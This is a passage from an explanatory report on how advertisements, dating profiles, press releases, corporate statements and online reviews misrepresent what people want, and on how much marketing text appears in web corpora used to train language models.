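In the Irish study, O'Driscoll coded every advertisement in an Irish Film Institute archive covering the 1960s to the 1980s. Values she classed as modern, such as enjoyment, success, technology and adventure, were dominant in 132 of the 214 advertisements (62%). Traditional values, including family, health, patriotism and work, were dominant in 20%. Only two advertisements were mainly about work.

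O'Driscoll compared these results with historians' accounts of the period and found a partial match. Ireland was opening up to foreign investment and culture, and a growing middle class had more money to spend than its parents had. Advertisements for overseas holidays fit that history. But one travel company kept advertising holidays through the 1970s and into the 1980s, although personal disposable income fell by about 12% between 1979 and 1982. A carpet advertisement from the 1970s shows a young couple with little money in a room with almost no furniture, but it opens on a champagne bottle and closes on a country manor. O'Driscoll concludes that her results arguably lend some support to the distorted mirror view. Historians' accounts are a looser standard than a survey, though, because a reader can find in them both a decade of optimism and a decade of church censorship.

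Calculated from O'Driscoll's published counts, the correlation across the 19 values is 0.68 between the 1960s and 1970s profiles, 0.69 between the 1970s and 1980s, and only 0.35 between the 1960s and 1980s. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, success/status fell from 15.5% of advertisements to 5%, while tradition rose from 1.4% to 10%. These figures suggest that the profile of Irish advertising changed more than Pollay and Gallagher's results would imply, but the evidence is weak. Only 40 of the advertisements come from the 1980s, so the rise of tradition rests on four of them, and O'Driscoll had to estimate the decade for 146 of the 214 advertisements from fashions, celebrities and the use of colour.

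Advertisements are selective about the people they show as well as the values they promote. Erika Paulson and Tom O'Guinn examined more than 1,300 American print advertisements from 1950 to 2015. The Wisconsin School of Business, where O'Guinn teaches, reports that the middle, upper-middle and upper classes were greatly overrepresented relative to their share of the population, while the working and lower classes were underrepresented. According to CreativeX, an advertising data company, working-class people were 4.2% of the characters in the study's 2010 advertisements, while 30% of Americans in one poll called themselves working class. The upper class was 13.1% of the characters and 6.1% of the population.

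In the working-class comparison, coders judged class from cues such as clothing, occupation, setting and possessions, while the poll asked people to describe themselves. Someone who feels working class might look middle class in a photograph of a tidy kitchen, but this difference in method is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold gap. An AI system that treated the people in advertisements as a sample of the public would give too much weight to what richer households want. This could happen even if advertisers depict their own customers accurately, as a company that sells expensive cars may do.

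The pattern is older than 1950. *Advertising as Social Tableaux*, by the historian Roland Marchand, examines American advertisements of the 1920s and 1930s that claimed to show real scenes from contemporary life. The advertisements showed a very narrow layer of society and left out slums and working-class households. Marchand thought such scenes were closer to "social fantasy" than to social reality. They might show how people wished to live, or at least how advertisers thought people wished to live. In the terms used here, they are poor evidence of actual desires and possibly better evidence of ideals.

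Advertisers also remove specific details. *Advertising as Capitalist Realism* describes a 1980 Volkswagen advertisement photographed in front of the Capitol in Washington. The makers airbrushed out a statue of Ulysses S. Grant because the part showing above the car looked confusing. National advertisements tend to show abstract people on generic occasions, such as "the birthday party" or "the weekend". An AI system learning from them would find little about wants that come from a person's circumstances, such as a bad knee or a long commute.

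Several researchers have used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which have the advantage of also appearing in surveys around the world. Jere and Burgess (2014) coded 244 advertisements from the South African magazine *Drum*, in a study of how advertisers use women to deliver a message. Achievement and power ranked highest. Jere and Burgess point out that this appears to conflict with values inspired by ubuntu, a southern African ethic that stresses people's ties to one another. This result also differed from earlier findings, so it may not hold for advertising in general.

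In the United States, mainstream respondents to Schwartz's survey give high priority to self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence, and rank power and achievement lowest. The marketing academic Terence Shimp, quoted by the Common Cause Foundation, thinks six of Schwartz's ten values drive most consumer behaviour, so advertisers must appeal to those. The other four, which roughly correspond to caring about other people, the community and the natural world, are less typical reasons to buy things. If Shimp is right, advertisers have a reason to show concern for others less often than people feel it. His argument is about what should sell, but the Common Cause Foundation goes further and states that most advertising money goes on appeals to status, image and wealth. It gives no count of advertisements to support this.

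### Evidence that advertisements follow society

The best evidence for the mirror position concerns gender. A meta-analysis of gender roles in advertising found that stereotypes were still common, especially in the occupations given to women and men. Stereotyping had declined over the years, almost entirely because of changes in countries with high "masculinity", the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's term for cultures that prize achievement and competition and keep the roles of men and women distinct. Using a statistical model, the researchers also found that advertisements depended on changes in society's gender roles and values, rather than the reverse.

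American magazines show a similar trend. In 3,212 advertisements from 1950 to 2000, the roles given to women and men became fairly equal, but the pictures still positioned women as subordinate to men in subtler ways.

Comparisons between countries also support the view that advertisements reflect people's values. *Measuring Culture Outside the Head* (Morling and Lamoreaux, 2008) pooled studies of cultural products, including advertisements and popular texts. Products from Western countries, mostly the United States, were more individualistic and less collectivistic than products from Korea, Japan, China and Mexico. The differences were larger than those psychologists find when they ask people in different countries about themselves.

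Zhang and Harwood (2003), in *Modernization and Tradition in an Age of Globalization*, coded 496 commercials from three Chinese television stations in the summer of 2000. The most common themes were, in order, product quality, family, modernity, beauty and youth, and pleasure. Family was well down the list in Ireland, but the two studies are decades apart and used different coding schemes, so the comparison is only suggestive. Zhang and Shavitt, whose study Onay reviews, made a better comparison within China, between advertisements for different audiences. Individualism and modernity were more prominent in advertisements aimed at young urban adults, and tradition and collectivism in those aimed at a mass audience. Advertisers apparently adjusted the values in their advertisements to fit each audience.

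Onay reads the Turkish results, too, as evidence that advertising mirrors society's values. The most frequent values were modern (53%), youthful (48%) and mild, meaning roughly moderate and inoffensive (45.5%). Onay considers these the values of the upper-middle class that Turkish advertisers usually target, in a country with a young and increasingly conservative population. That may be so, but Onay did not compare the counts with a survey, and almost any plausible result could have been matched with some feature of Turkish society afterwards. Advertisements that mirror the upper-middle class would still give a distorted picture of the country as a whole.

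### Right about differences, wrong about levels

These findings may not conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Pollay and Gallagher compared many values within one society, while the studies of gender and individualism compared one value across decades or countries. Advertisements can accurately reflect how a value differs between periods or countries and still misrepresent the relative importance of different values within a society.

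The earlier rule for car advertisements shows how. It set the depicted share at 0.6 plus half the true share $t$. If two countries have the same rule, the constant disappears when a learner subtracts one from the other:

$$d_A - d_B = 0.5\,(t_A - t_B)$$

Here $d$ is the share of advertisements that show adventure. If 20% of buyers want adventure in one country and 40% in a second, then 70% of advertisements show it in the first and 80% in the second. Both shares are far higher than the shares of buyers who want adventure, but the learner would correctly conclude that more buyers want it in the second country.

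The same thing can happen with a whole value profile. In the following invented example, people in two countries name the value that matters most to them, and coders record the main value in each advertisement.

| Value | Country A, people | Country A, advertisements | Country B, people | Country B, advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 50% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Success | 20% | 40% | 30% | 45% |
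| Fun | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

Within country A, the correlation between people's values and those in advertisements is about −0.84, so a learner that took the advertisements at face value would rank family last when people there rank it first. Yet comparing the two countries' advertisements correctly shows that people in country A care more about family and less about success than people in country B. Advertising would therefore look badly distorted in a Pollay-style study of either country but accurate in a cross-cultural study of both.

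This reconciliation is plausible but unproven, since the studies behind it used different advertisements, categories and countries. It also depends on the constant being the same everywhere, and the Turkish data give a reason to doubt that. Onay found that values varied strongly with the product. Youth appeared in 62 of the 74 advertisements (84%) for drinks, personal care and cosmetics, but in only 40% of the rest. If those three kinds of product made up half of all advertising in a country with the same tastes, youth would appear in 62% of its advertisements, compared with 48% in Turkey. A learner might mistake this difference in what companies were selling for a difference in values. The same problem affects comparisons over time if, for instance, a ban removes cigarette advertising or a new industry starts to advertise heavily.

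### The desired and the desirable

The correlation may also be low because advertisements appeal to what people want, while surveys about values record what they approve of. Hofstede called these the desired, which is what people want for themselves, and the desirable, which is what they think people ought to want. The two can differ or even conflict. Marieke de Mooij, who writes on advertising across cultures, used the distinction to explain why advertisements sometimes seem to reverse the norms of their own culture. For example, a society that prizes independence may contain many people who want more company, so a brewer there has good reason to show a table of friends. Belonging would then rank near the top in a count of the values in beer advertisements, even if people put independence there when surveyed about their principles.

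The desired is close to actual desire, as this reference uses the term. The desirable is related to an endorsed ideal, but it is a norm for people in general, and someone can accept a norm while having little wish to live by it.

If de Mooij is right, part of the gap that Pollay and Gallagher found may come from the surveys. People who answer a questionnaire about values may report what is desirable, partly because it makes them look good. Their answers may also be incomplete, since Onay, drawing on de Mooij, notes that people learn values unconsciously and are aware of only some of them. The advertisements could then be a better guide than the surveys to what people will choose, and an AI system that corrected its picture of human values to match the surveys would shift it from what people desire towards what they consider desirable.

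Morling and Lamoreaux found that cultural products mostly match their culture's values, which counts against the idea that advertisements usually show what a culture's norms leave people short of. If that idea were right, American advertisements would emphasize togetherness and Japanese ones would emphasize lone individuals. Some evidence does fit the idea. Achievement and power lead in a South African magazine despite the ethic of ubuntu, and enjoyment leads in Irish television advertisements from a period when the Catholic Church still had great influence over public morals. But Pollay's account predicts the same results, because enjoyment and status are also easy to attach to products and easy to film.

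The idea is also too flexible to test, because an advertisement that agrees with a norm can count as showing the desirable, and one that conflicts with it as showing the desired. A testable version would specify in advance which norms advertisers will reverse. Records of behaviour would help more than further surveys. The beer advertisements portray the desires of people in the independent society accurately if those people spend their free evenings and spare money on company. If they mostly stay at home and are content to, the advertisements reflect only what looks good on a screen.

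### What the samples leave out

A content analysis usually counts each advertisement once, so one that ran a thousand times during popular programmes has the same weight as one that ran twice, although for many purposes the first is far more representative of what viewers saw. Samples drawn from archives are also limited to the advertisements someone kept. Researchers cannot tell from a count why an advertiser chose a value or whether the choice worked. Advertisers may keep using an appeal out of habit, so its frequency is evidence of what they believed would sell, but only indirect evidence of what sold.

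Nearly all the advertisements discussed so far appeared in print or on television, most of them before 2010, whereas language models learn largely from the web. The American results matter most in the debate, and the data Pollay presented in 1988 end in 1980.

Studies of online advertising don't yet fill the gap. *Gender stereotypes in original digital video advertising* examined 324 online videos that had won awards from marketing professionals. It found no statistically significant association between gender and any of ten attributes, including role, credibility, setting and type of product, although the central figures were more often men. Award juries choose work that their profession admires, so the sample may reflect the professional subculture Pollay described more than it reflects ordinary advertisements. The result may therefore not mean that online advertising in general has moved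 beyond the stereotypes of television. The study also concerns how advertisements portray women and men, and it includes no survey of people's values to compare with its counts.

Advertisements by influencers, who earn money by promoting products to their followers, are harder to sample. Onay could take the first hundred television advertisements of a month because every viewer of a channel saw the same ones. Social media companies show each user a different selection, so researchers have no common schedule to sample from. They would also have to decide which posts are advertisements, since a paid post like the gym member's photograph can look identical to an unpaid one.

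## Studies of how self-presentation and publicity depart from conduct

Most content analyses that compare advertisements with the public use surveys, so their conclusions depend on respondents answering candidly. Researchers can check some of what people and organisations publish about themselves against firmer evidence, such as a measured weight, a scientific paper or an emissions record. Few of the studies that do this directly measure what people want, but they show how far published accounts depart from the facts when the author has something to gain, and whether the departures follow a pattern.

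### Dating and social network profiles

For *Separating Fact From Fiction*, Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008) invited 80 online daters in New York, half of them women, to a laboratory. The recruiting advertisements did not mention deception. The researchers measured each person's height and weight, took their age from their driving licence, and compared these figures with their dating profile. They ignored differences of up to half an inch or five pounds, to allow for rounding and clothing. They found that 81% of the daters had given at least one wrong figure in their profile. About 60% had misstated their weight, 48% their height and 19% their age.

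Most of the gaps between daters' profiles and their actual figures were small. Women's profiles understated their weight by 8.5 pounds on average, and men's by two or three. Men added about half an inch to their height, while women added almost nothing. Profile ages were about half a year too low. A few gaps were much larger, including one of 35 pounds. The errors mostly flattered the dater, whereas honest mistakes would have gone in both directions about equally. Daters whose figures were further off also tended to rate them as less accurate, so many of them probably knew the figures were wrong.

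Toma and colleagues suggest that daters want to compare well with their rivals but also expect to meet the people who read their profiles. The daters' own ratings fit this explanation. They said they were most accurate about their relationship status and children, where a lie would eventually come out, and least accurate about their photographs.

A 2010 study of social networks seems to contradict this picture. Psychologists saved the profiles of 236 young users of Facebook and similar German sites, and asked students to judge each owner's personality from the profile alone. They compared these impressions with the owner's actual personality and with the person the owner would ideally like to be. To measure actual personality, they used questionnaires completed by the owner and, in the American half of the study, by four friends. The students' impressions correlated with actual personality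 at 0.41 for openness, 0.39 for extraversion and 0.27 for conscientiousness. With actual personality held constant, the owner's ideal predicted almost nothing about the students' impressions.

Both results can be right, just as advertisements can be right about differences between countries and wrong about levels. Three friends who would score 3, 5 and 7 out of ten for sociability might post only their liveliest evenings and come across as 5, 7 and 9, but their apparent scores would still correlate perfectly with their real ones. Similarly, the figures in dating profiles, combined with the dater's sex, accounted for at least 95% of the variation in measured height, weight and age, because errors such as an extra half inch of height were small compared with the differences between people.

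The social network study could also have missed some idealisation. Every profile might make its owner look kinder than they are. But if nearly everyone wants to seem kind, people's ideals hardly differ, so those ideals can't explain why some profiles look kinder than others. The German half measured actual personality only from the owners' own answers, so someone who flattered themselves equally in the questionnaire and the profile would have counted as accurate. The American half is more convincing because it included friends' reports, and the results in the two countries did not differ significantly.

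### Press releases and the news that follows them

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, checked 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with 668 news stories, against the scientific papers they described. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For example, a paper might report that people who drink wine have higher rates of cancer, while the release says that wine increases the risk of cancer.

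Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the analysis on 348 press releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015.

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases, 2011 | Releases, 2014–15 | News after an exaggerated release / after an accurate one, 2011 | The same, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
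| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Animal result applied to people | 36% | 21% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |
| Stronger advice | 40% | 51% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |

The results for causal claims and animal research held up well, but the link between exaggerated advice in press releases and exaggerated advice in the news disappeared. Bratton and colleagues attribute this to the definition of exaggerated advice. If a study links chocolate to better health and a press officer adds a warning not to eat too much of it, the warning counts as exaggerated advice.

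These are associations, and an exciting topic might lead press officers and journalists to overstate a finding independently of each other. Either way, a news story that repeats a press release looks like independent reporting. An AI system that discounted press releases but not newspapers would still learn much of the slant.

The exaggeration also seems to bring little reward. Neither British study found that exaggerated releases got significantly more coverage, although a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues review found them 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Bratton and colleagues suspect that much of the exaggeration is unintentional. A learner that judged sources only by their motives, as with the acquaintance on commission, might therefore find no motive to exaggerate and trust the text too much.

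### What companies say about themselves

What companies leave out of their publicity can matter more than what they exaggerate. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. About 61% met their targets, 8% missed them, and the other 31% never disclosed the outcome.

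Only 12 companies issued press releases about whether they had met their targets, and all 12 had. The news media covered 48 successes and three failures. Someone who took the press releases as a fair sample would put the success rate at 100%, and someone who relied on the news would put it at 94%, even if every report were true. The lack of a press release is hardly informative either, because 621 of the 1,029 companies that didn't issue one had also met their targets.

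Some companies reported no outcome because they had replaced the target with a more ambitious one, so a missing outcome does not always mean failure. But Jiang and colleagues could work out some of the missing results from companies' published emissions, and 63% of those targets would have been missed. Companies had little reason to be frank, because announcing a target was followed by better media sentiment and higher environmental ratings, while missing one brought no detectable penalty. All of the target outcomes are based on the companies' own filings, so the real success rate could be lower.

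Comparing a company's reports over several years can reveal more than any single report. The University of St.Gallen's *Greenwashing at major US companies?* (2026) summarises an analysis of reports from 105 large American companies between 2010 and 2021. In 55% of cases, the emissions target or the figures behind it changed over time without explanation. Companies with such inconsistencies met their targets 30% of the time, compared with 86% for the rest. Part of this difference may come from the definitions, because quietly abandoning a target counts as an inconsistency. Some companies also met targets in the same year they announced them or within two years, which suggests they were describing what they had already done.

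General statements of commitment can be even less informative. *Diversity Washing* (Baker, Larcker and colleagues, 2024) counted words about diversity in the financial filings of nearly all American public companies from 2008 to 2021, and compared the counts with the share of each company's American employees who were women or not white. More diverse companies discussed diversity more, but workforce makeup explained less than 1% of the variation in how much companies discussed it. Companies that said the most relative to their diversity went on to hire fewer women and non-white people, and were more likely to incur penalties for discrimination.

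Counting words is a crude way to measure what a company claims, and the workforce figures are estimated from names and online profiles. Many of the results lose statistical significance when Baker and colleagues compare each company with itself over time instead of with other companies. The evidence for differences between companies that talk more and companies that talk less is therefore stronger than the evidence for what happens when a company starts to talk more.

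Other studies find that companies' public commitments sometimes match their conduct. Columbia Business School describes research on companies that published specific diversity targets. Their workforces became more diverse, though not necessarily because of the targets. Coen, Herman and Pegram (2022), in *An empirical analysis of the climate 'talk–walk' hypothesis*, compared 725 sustainability reports with changes in emissions over ten years and found that some commitments were genuine, while many were little more than greenwashing. An AI system learning from corporate statements should probably give specific, checkable targets more weight than general enthusiasm.

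### Who writes product reviews

Most product reviewers are customers with nothing to sell, but they choose whether to write, and people with strong opinions are more likely to do so. The earlier car example left out this bias by assuming that reviews were perfectly representative.

Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, including Amazon, Yelp and Expedia. They call a set of five-point ratings polar if more than 40% are ones or fives, because an even spread would produce exactly 40%. Ratings were polar on more than two-thirds of the platforms, usually with a large peak at the highest rating and a smaller one at the lowest. Platforms where people reviewed many products had fewer extreme ratings. In an experiment, people told to review the last product they had used gave less extreme ratings than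 people who could choose what to review. The experiment is strong evidence that choosing what to review causes some of the polarity.

An invented example with 1,000 buyers shows how large the effect can be.

| Rating | Buyers who hold this opinion | Share who write a review | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| 2 stars | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 3 stars | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| 4 stars | 350 | 4% | 14 |
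| 5 stars | 200 | 25% | 50 |

Every review is honest, but the average review is 4.05 stars, while the average opinion among all buyers is 3.55. Only a quarter of buyers hold an extreme opinion, yet 71% of reviews are extreme.

Selection also happens earlier, at purchase, because people mostly buy what they expect to like. Fake reviews add a further distortion, which can be positive or negative. Economists who compared two travel sites found signs that some hotels were posting fake praise of themselves and fake criticism of their neighbours.

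Reviewers' standards also change. In *Shifting Standards or Changing Preferences?*, Wu, Fang and Sun used language models to compare the text of nearly seven million Yelp reviews with their star ratings. They attribute 65% of the growth in five-star ratings to people giving more stars for similar experiences, but 80% of the growth in one-star ratings to worse experiences. Columbia Business School, summarizing work by Schoenmueller and colleagues, advises shoppers to pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the stars, since the number seems to track consumers' preferences more closely.

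### How candid people are in surveys

A survey answer is also a form of self-presentation, even if only an interviewer sees it. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good. It is hard to identify from a gap between answers and conduct, because the gap can have other causes. On average, the New York daters rated lying in a profile at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable), yet four in five had a wrong figure in their own. They may have been trying to impress the researchers, or they may have sincerely held an ideal that they failed to live up to.

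Where records exist, researchers can check answers against them. For example, they can ask people whether they voted and then consult the electoral register. Poor memory also produces wrong answers, but these are less likely to be mostly flattering. Researchers can also question some people in person and others on a private form. If the form group reports more drinking, the difference is an estimate of how much the interviewer's presence affects answers.

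Psychologists also use questionnaires about improbable virtues. The best known, the Marlowe–Crowne scale of 1960, includes the statement that one has never intensely disliked anyone. People who claim many of these virtues are probably trying to look good, so researchers check whether they also give more flattering answers elsewhere. But some high scorers may really be unusually kind, and correcting for their scores would then remove a real difference.

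A method called randomised response protects people who tell the truth. Each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what any single "yes" means, but if the true share is $t$, the expected share of "yes" answers is

$$y = 0.5 + 0.5\,t$$

If 60% say "yes", then $t$ is 20%. If only 12% admitted the same thing when asked directly, the bias would be about eight percentage points. The method is less precise than asking directly, because solving for $t$ doubles any sampling error in $y$. A related method, the list experiment, asks people only how many statements on a list apply to them. Half of them see an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people it applies to.

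These methods work best for things people either have or haven't done. No record shows how much someone values self-respect, and few people would need the privacy of a coin toss to admit that they value it. In value surveys, bias matters most when it is uneven. If people rate every value a point too high, the ranking stays the same, but if they inflate only the values that others admire, the ranking changes and advertisements seem to match people's values better or worse than they do. Asking people to rank values instead of rating them stops them from calling everything important, but they can still put the admirable ones first.

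### Which distortions a learner could reverse

Whether a learner can reverse these distortions depends on the constant and the slope, as it did with the car advertisements.

Dating profiles are the easiest case to correct, because the slope between stated and actual values is close to one. Adding 8.5 pounds to every woman's stated weight would give the right average for the women in the study. It would be less useful for estimating any one woman's weight, because the gaps between stated and actual weight had a standard deviation of 8.9 pounds. A learner also couldn't assign each person a single honesty score, because how much people misstated their height was unrelated to how much they misstated their weight. The correction could still be good enough for a system that learns about a population, but it might not be for a personal assistant. It is also based on 80 volunteers who used dating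 sites in the 2000s, so it may not apply to today's apps.

The rate of exaggeration in press releases changes over time. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), Bratton, Adams and colleagues used a stricter definition of exaggeration and found unsupported causal claims in 19% of releases in 2011, 28% in early 2014 and 13% in early 2015. The drop in 2015 came just after Sumner and colleagues published their findings, but it may have been chance. An AI system that used the 2014 rate to correct for exaggeration in the 2015 releases would have discounted them too heavily. The scientific papers are also an imperfect standard for judging the releases, because about 40% of the papers based on correlations made causal claims themselves.

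For corporate talk about diversity, the slope is nearly zero, so even a precise estimate of the constant would reveal little about a particular company's workforce. With reviews, the true opinions can in principle be recovered. In the invented example, dividing the number of reviews at each rating by the share of those buyers who write one recovers them exactly. But each three-star review there represents 50 buyers, so a learner that estimated the writing rate at 3% instead of 2% would count 200 lukewarm buyers instead of 300. A shop that knows who bought what could estimate these rates by surveying a random sample of customers, but someone who has only the reviews couldn't.

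All these corrections depend on an outside measurement, and for most preferences nobody has made one. A learner can still use the direction of the distortion. Daters who add half an inch to their height, if men, or subtract eight pounds from their weight, if women, reveal what they think potential partners want. This is only indirect evidence of what those partners want, because the daters could be wrong about each other.

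## How much training text is marketing, publicity or self-description

In the invented car example, advertisements made up 60% of the text, and the learner's error grew in proportion to that share. Audits of real web corpora have found far less marketing and publicity, roughly a seventh to a fifth of the text. The share probably varies a lot between subjects, though, and the overall figure is a poor guide to the texts a learner would consult about any one purchase.

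### Sorting pages by format

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages, which doesn't label pages by type. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built WebOrganizer to add such labels. It assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as travel or health, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or news article. Format covers a page's style, purpose and origin, so it is close to register.

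Wettig and colleagues first used a large language model, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, to label about 100,000 pages by format, based on each page's address and text. The prompt defined all 24 formats, included five difficult worked examples, and listed the formats in a new random order each time because models tend to pick options in certain positions. Labelling a whole corpus with such a large model would have cost too much, so they trained a 140-million-parameter model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. They trained the small model on a million labels from a cheaper Llama model, then on 80,000 from the large one.

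On test pages, the small model chose the same format as the large one 91.8% of the time, and 80.5% of the time for the format it handled worst. These figures cover only the 79% of pages where the large model was at least 75% confident. Accuracy is probably lower on ambiguous pages, such as a company blog post that gives useful advice. The figures measure agreement with another model, not with people. The large model made the same choices 97% of the time when the formats and worked examples were given in a different order.

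Wettig and colleagues removed duplicates and obvious junk from Common Crawl text, then labelled 200 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of what remained.

| Format | Share of corpus | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% | Descriptions and promotions of goods and services |
| Organisational news | 3.4% | Press releases, organisations' blog posts |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | Keyword-stuffed pages, short advertisements, pages with no apparent purpose |
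| Organisation's "about" page | 1.7% | Self-descriptions by companies, universities, agencies, charities |
| **Marketing and publicity** | **18.8%** | |
| Personal blog | 22.9% | Individuals' experiences and opinions |
| Personal "about" page | 1.1% | Profiles and introductions |
| User review | 1.9% | Reviews on sites such as Yelp and TripAdvisor |

So marketing and publicity do not dominate this corpus. Adding every personal blog and profile brings the total to only 42.8%, and many bloggers write candidly about their lives. If 18.8% of the text in the car example were advertisements and the rest were candid, the learner would estimate that 29% of buyers want adventure, compared with the true figure of 20% and the original estimate of 50%.

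The corpus contains six times as much text from product pages as from user reviews. A learner that relied on only those two formats to find out what buyers want would be reading 86% marketing. People also discuss their purchases in blogs and comment sections, which make up another 8.3% of the corpus, so the real share of marketing is lower than 86%.

### Other ways of counting

Myntti and colleagues used a classifier to sort pages from a different English corpus, drawn from both Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, into nine main registers. "Informational persuasion", the register for advertisements and commercial sites, has about 421 billion of the roughly 2,849 billion tokens in the nine registers, or about 15%. Leaving out machine-translated pages, which form their own register regardless of purpose, raises the share to about 17%.

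The 15% is approximate because it is a sum across registers, and a page can belong to several registers or to none. The published counts also include 781 billion tokens for "description" but only 695 billion for its parent category, "informational description", so the two rows must follow different counting rules. Still, product pages, spam and organisations' "about" pages come to 15.4% in WebOrganizer, which is reassuringly close given that the two teams used different corpora and categories.

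Human labels also exist, but only for whole websites. For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) trained annotators to record the purpose of nearly 4,000 of the largest websites in three open corpora, plus 2,000 chosen at random. They estimate that e-commerce sites supply 20% of the tokens in C4, 18% in Dolma and 33% in RefinedWeb. The margins of error are very wide, and the C4 figure could be from about 2% to 38%. E-commerce sites also include customer reviews, so not all of their text is the seller's marketing.

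Longpre and colleagues estimate that sites with embedded advertisements supply between 24% and 45% of tokens. That range covers all the text on these sites, including the reporting in newspapers that run banner advertisements, so it doesn't measure how much of the text is advertising. About half of the 2,000 largest sites are news sites.

A page's format is only a rough guide to how far the page is trying to sell something. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, tried to measure this directly. They trained small language models to label documents on 18 properties, one of which is commercial bias, with five levels:

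- **None:** objective material such as academic papers.
- **Minimal:** a balanced text that mentions products, such as a fair review.
- **Moderate:** a mix of information and promotion, such as a useful company blog.
- **Heavy:** mostly promotion, including marketing articles disguised as information.
- **Pure marketing:** sales pages and advertising copy.

The commercial bias scale can separate pages that WebOrganizer groups together. A plain list of evening classes and a gushing advertisement for a business course are both product pages, but they should get different levels of commercial bias. Press releases have a separate label, which a document can have in addition to others.

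Idahl and colleagues have labelled more than three billion documents this way. They compared web text in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish that had all gone through the same processing. Commercial bias was among the properties that differed most between the languages, probably because websites differ from one language to another. An estimate from English text may therefore be wrong for a model that learns mainly from Finnish.

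They also examined 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, an English corpus. Even the "high" tier contained some heavily biased and purely promotional documents, although common quality filters remove most product pages.

Idahl and colleagues checked their labels against those of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 3,000 documents. Their best model scored 0.78 across all properties, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers acknowledge that both models could share blind spots. Both might mislabel a marketing article that reads like neutral advice.

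### Which way the counts are wrong

WebOrganizer's 18.8% includes a good deal of text that isn't persuasive and is unlikely to exaggerate anyone's desires. Its product pages include university course descriptions and, presumably, parts catalogues that list little more than dimensions. "Organisational news" covers a government agency's notices as well as a brand's announcements.

The count also misses persuasion in other formats, because each page gets only one label, for its most prominent format. A sponsored post on someone's blog counts as a personal blog, and a "best places to visit" article counts as a listicle (3.1% of the corpus) even if a tourist board paid for it. News articles make up 9.0%, and the British studies of health news found that journalists often repeat exaggerations from press releases. Some persuasive text isn't selling anything, such as sermons, which Myntti and colleagues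 file under "opinion", and election leaflets, which could end up in any of several categories.

These errors could roughly cancel out. If a quarter of product pages were plain catalogue text, the share would fall by 2.9 percentage points. If a tenth of blogs, listicles and news articles were really publicity, it would rise by 3.5 points. Nobody has measured either fraction, so the true share could easily be several points above or below 18.8%.

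### Shares within a single subject

A language model's answer about what car buyers want depends on what it learned from text about cars, where marketing could be far more common than in the corpus as a whole. Companies spend heavily on promoting cars, cosmetics and holidays, but hardly anyone advertises grief or friendship.

Wettig and colleagues report how strongly topics and formats are associated, but not the share of product pages within each topic. Their overall measure of the association is about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to independence. Because this is an average over the whole corpus, it doesn't rule out large differences between topics. Transportation, which includes cars, is only 2.7% of the text, travel 3.3%, and fashion and beauty 2.4%, so even an extreme mix of formats in these topics would barely change the average.

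They also score each pair of a topic $T$ and a format $F$ separately, with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(T,F)}{p(T)\,p(F)}}{\log \dfrac{1}{p(T,F)}}$$

Here $p(T,F)$ is the share of the corpus that has both topic $T$ and format $F$. The score is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Most pairs score close to 0, with exceptions such as documentation and software development.

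Even a low score can mean a big difference. At a score of zero, product pages would make up 11.5% of text about transportation, the same as everywhere else. At 0.1 they would make up about 19%, and at 0.2 about 30%. Product pages alone would reach the 60% in the car example at a score of about 0.4, which would stand out among so many values near zero.

Even 30% would underestimate the share of marketing in the text from which an AI system could learn why people buy cars. The figure excludes press releases and spam, and the topic also includes bus timetables, shipping and aviation, where much of the text gives no reason for wanting a car. Wettig and colleagues have released their labelled corpus, so other researchers could measure the share for a narrower subject.

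### Changes in the supply of web text

Website owners can tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues tracked these files and found that restrictions rose suddenly after OpenAI and Google introduced separate crawlers for AI training in 2023. In mid-2023, sites that fully barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler accounted for about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora. By April 2024, they accounted for 5% to 7%. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

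News publishers led the move to restrict crawlers. By April 2024, nearly 45% of the tokens from large news sites were off limits, compared with 3% a year earlier. Longpre and colleagues suggest that crawls that respect these limits may shift away from news, social media and forums and towards e-commerce and organisations' own sites. That shift would fit the sites' incentives, since a newspaper loses readers if a chatbot can relay its reporting, while a shop may want a chatbot to mention its products.

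However, the direct effect on the overall mix is small. If 7% of a corpus disappeared and none of the lost text was marketing, a marketing share of 18.8% would rise only to 20.2%. The loss could matter more for particular kinds of evidence, because people use forums to complain about what they bought, and news reports sometimes describe what people did instead of what they were meant to want. Robots.txt is also only a request. Publishers have accused several AI developers of ignoring it, and it doesn't affect copies that developers already hold.

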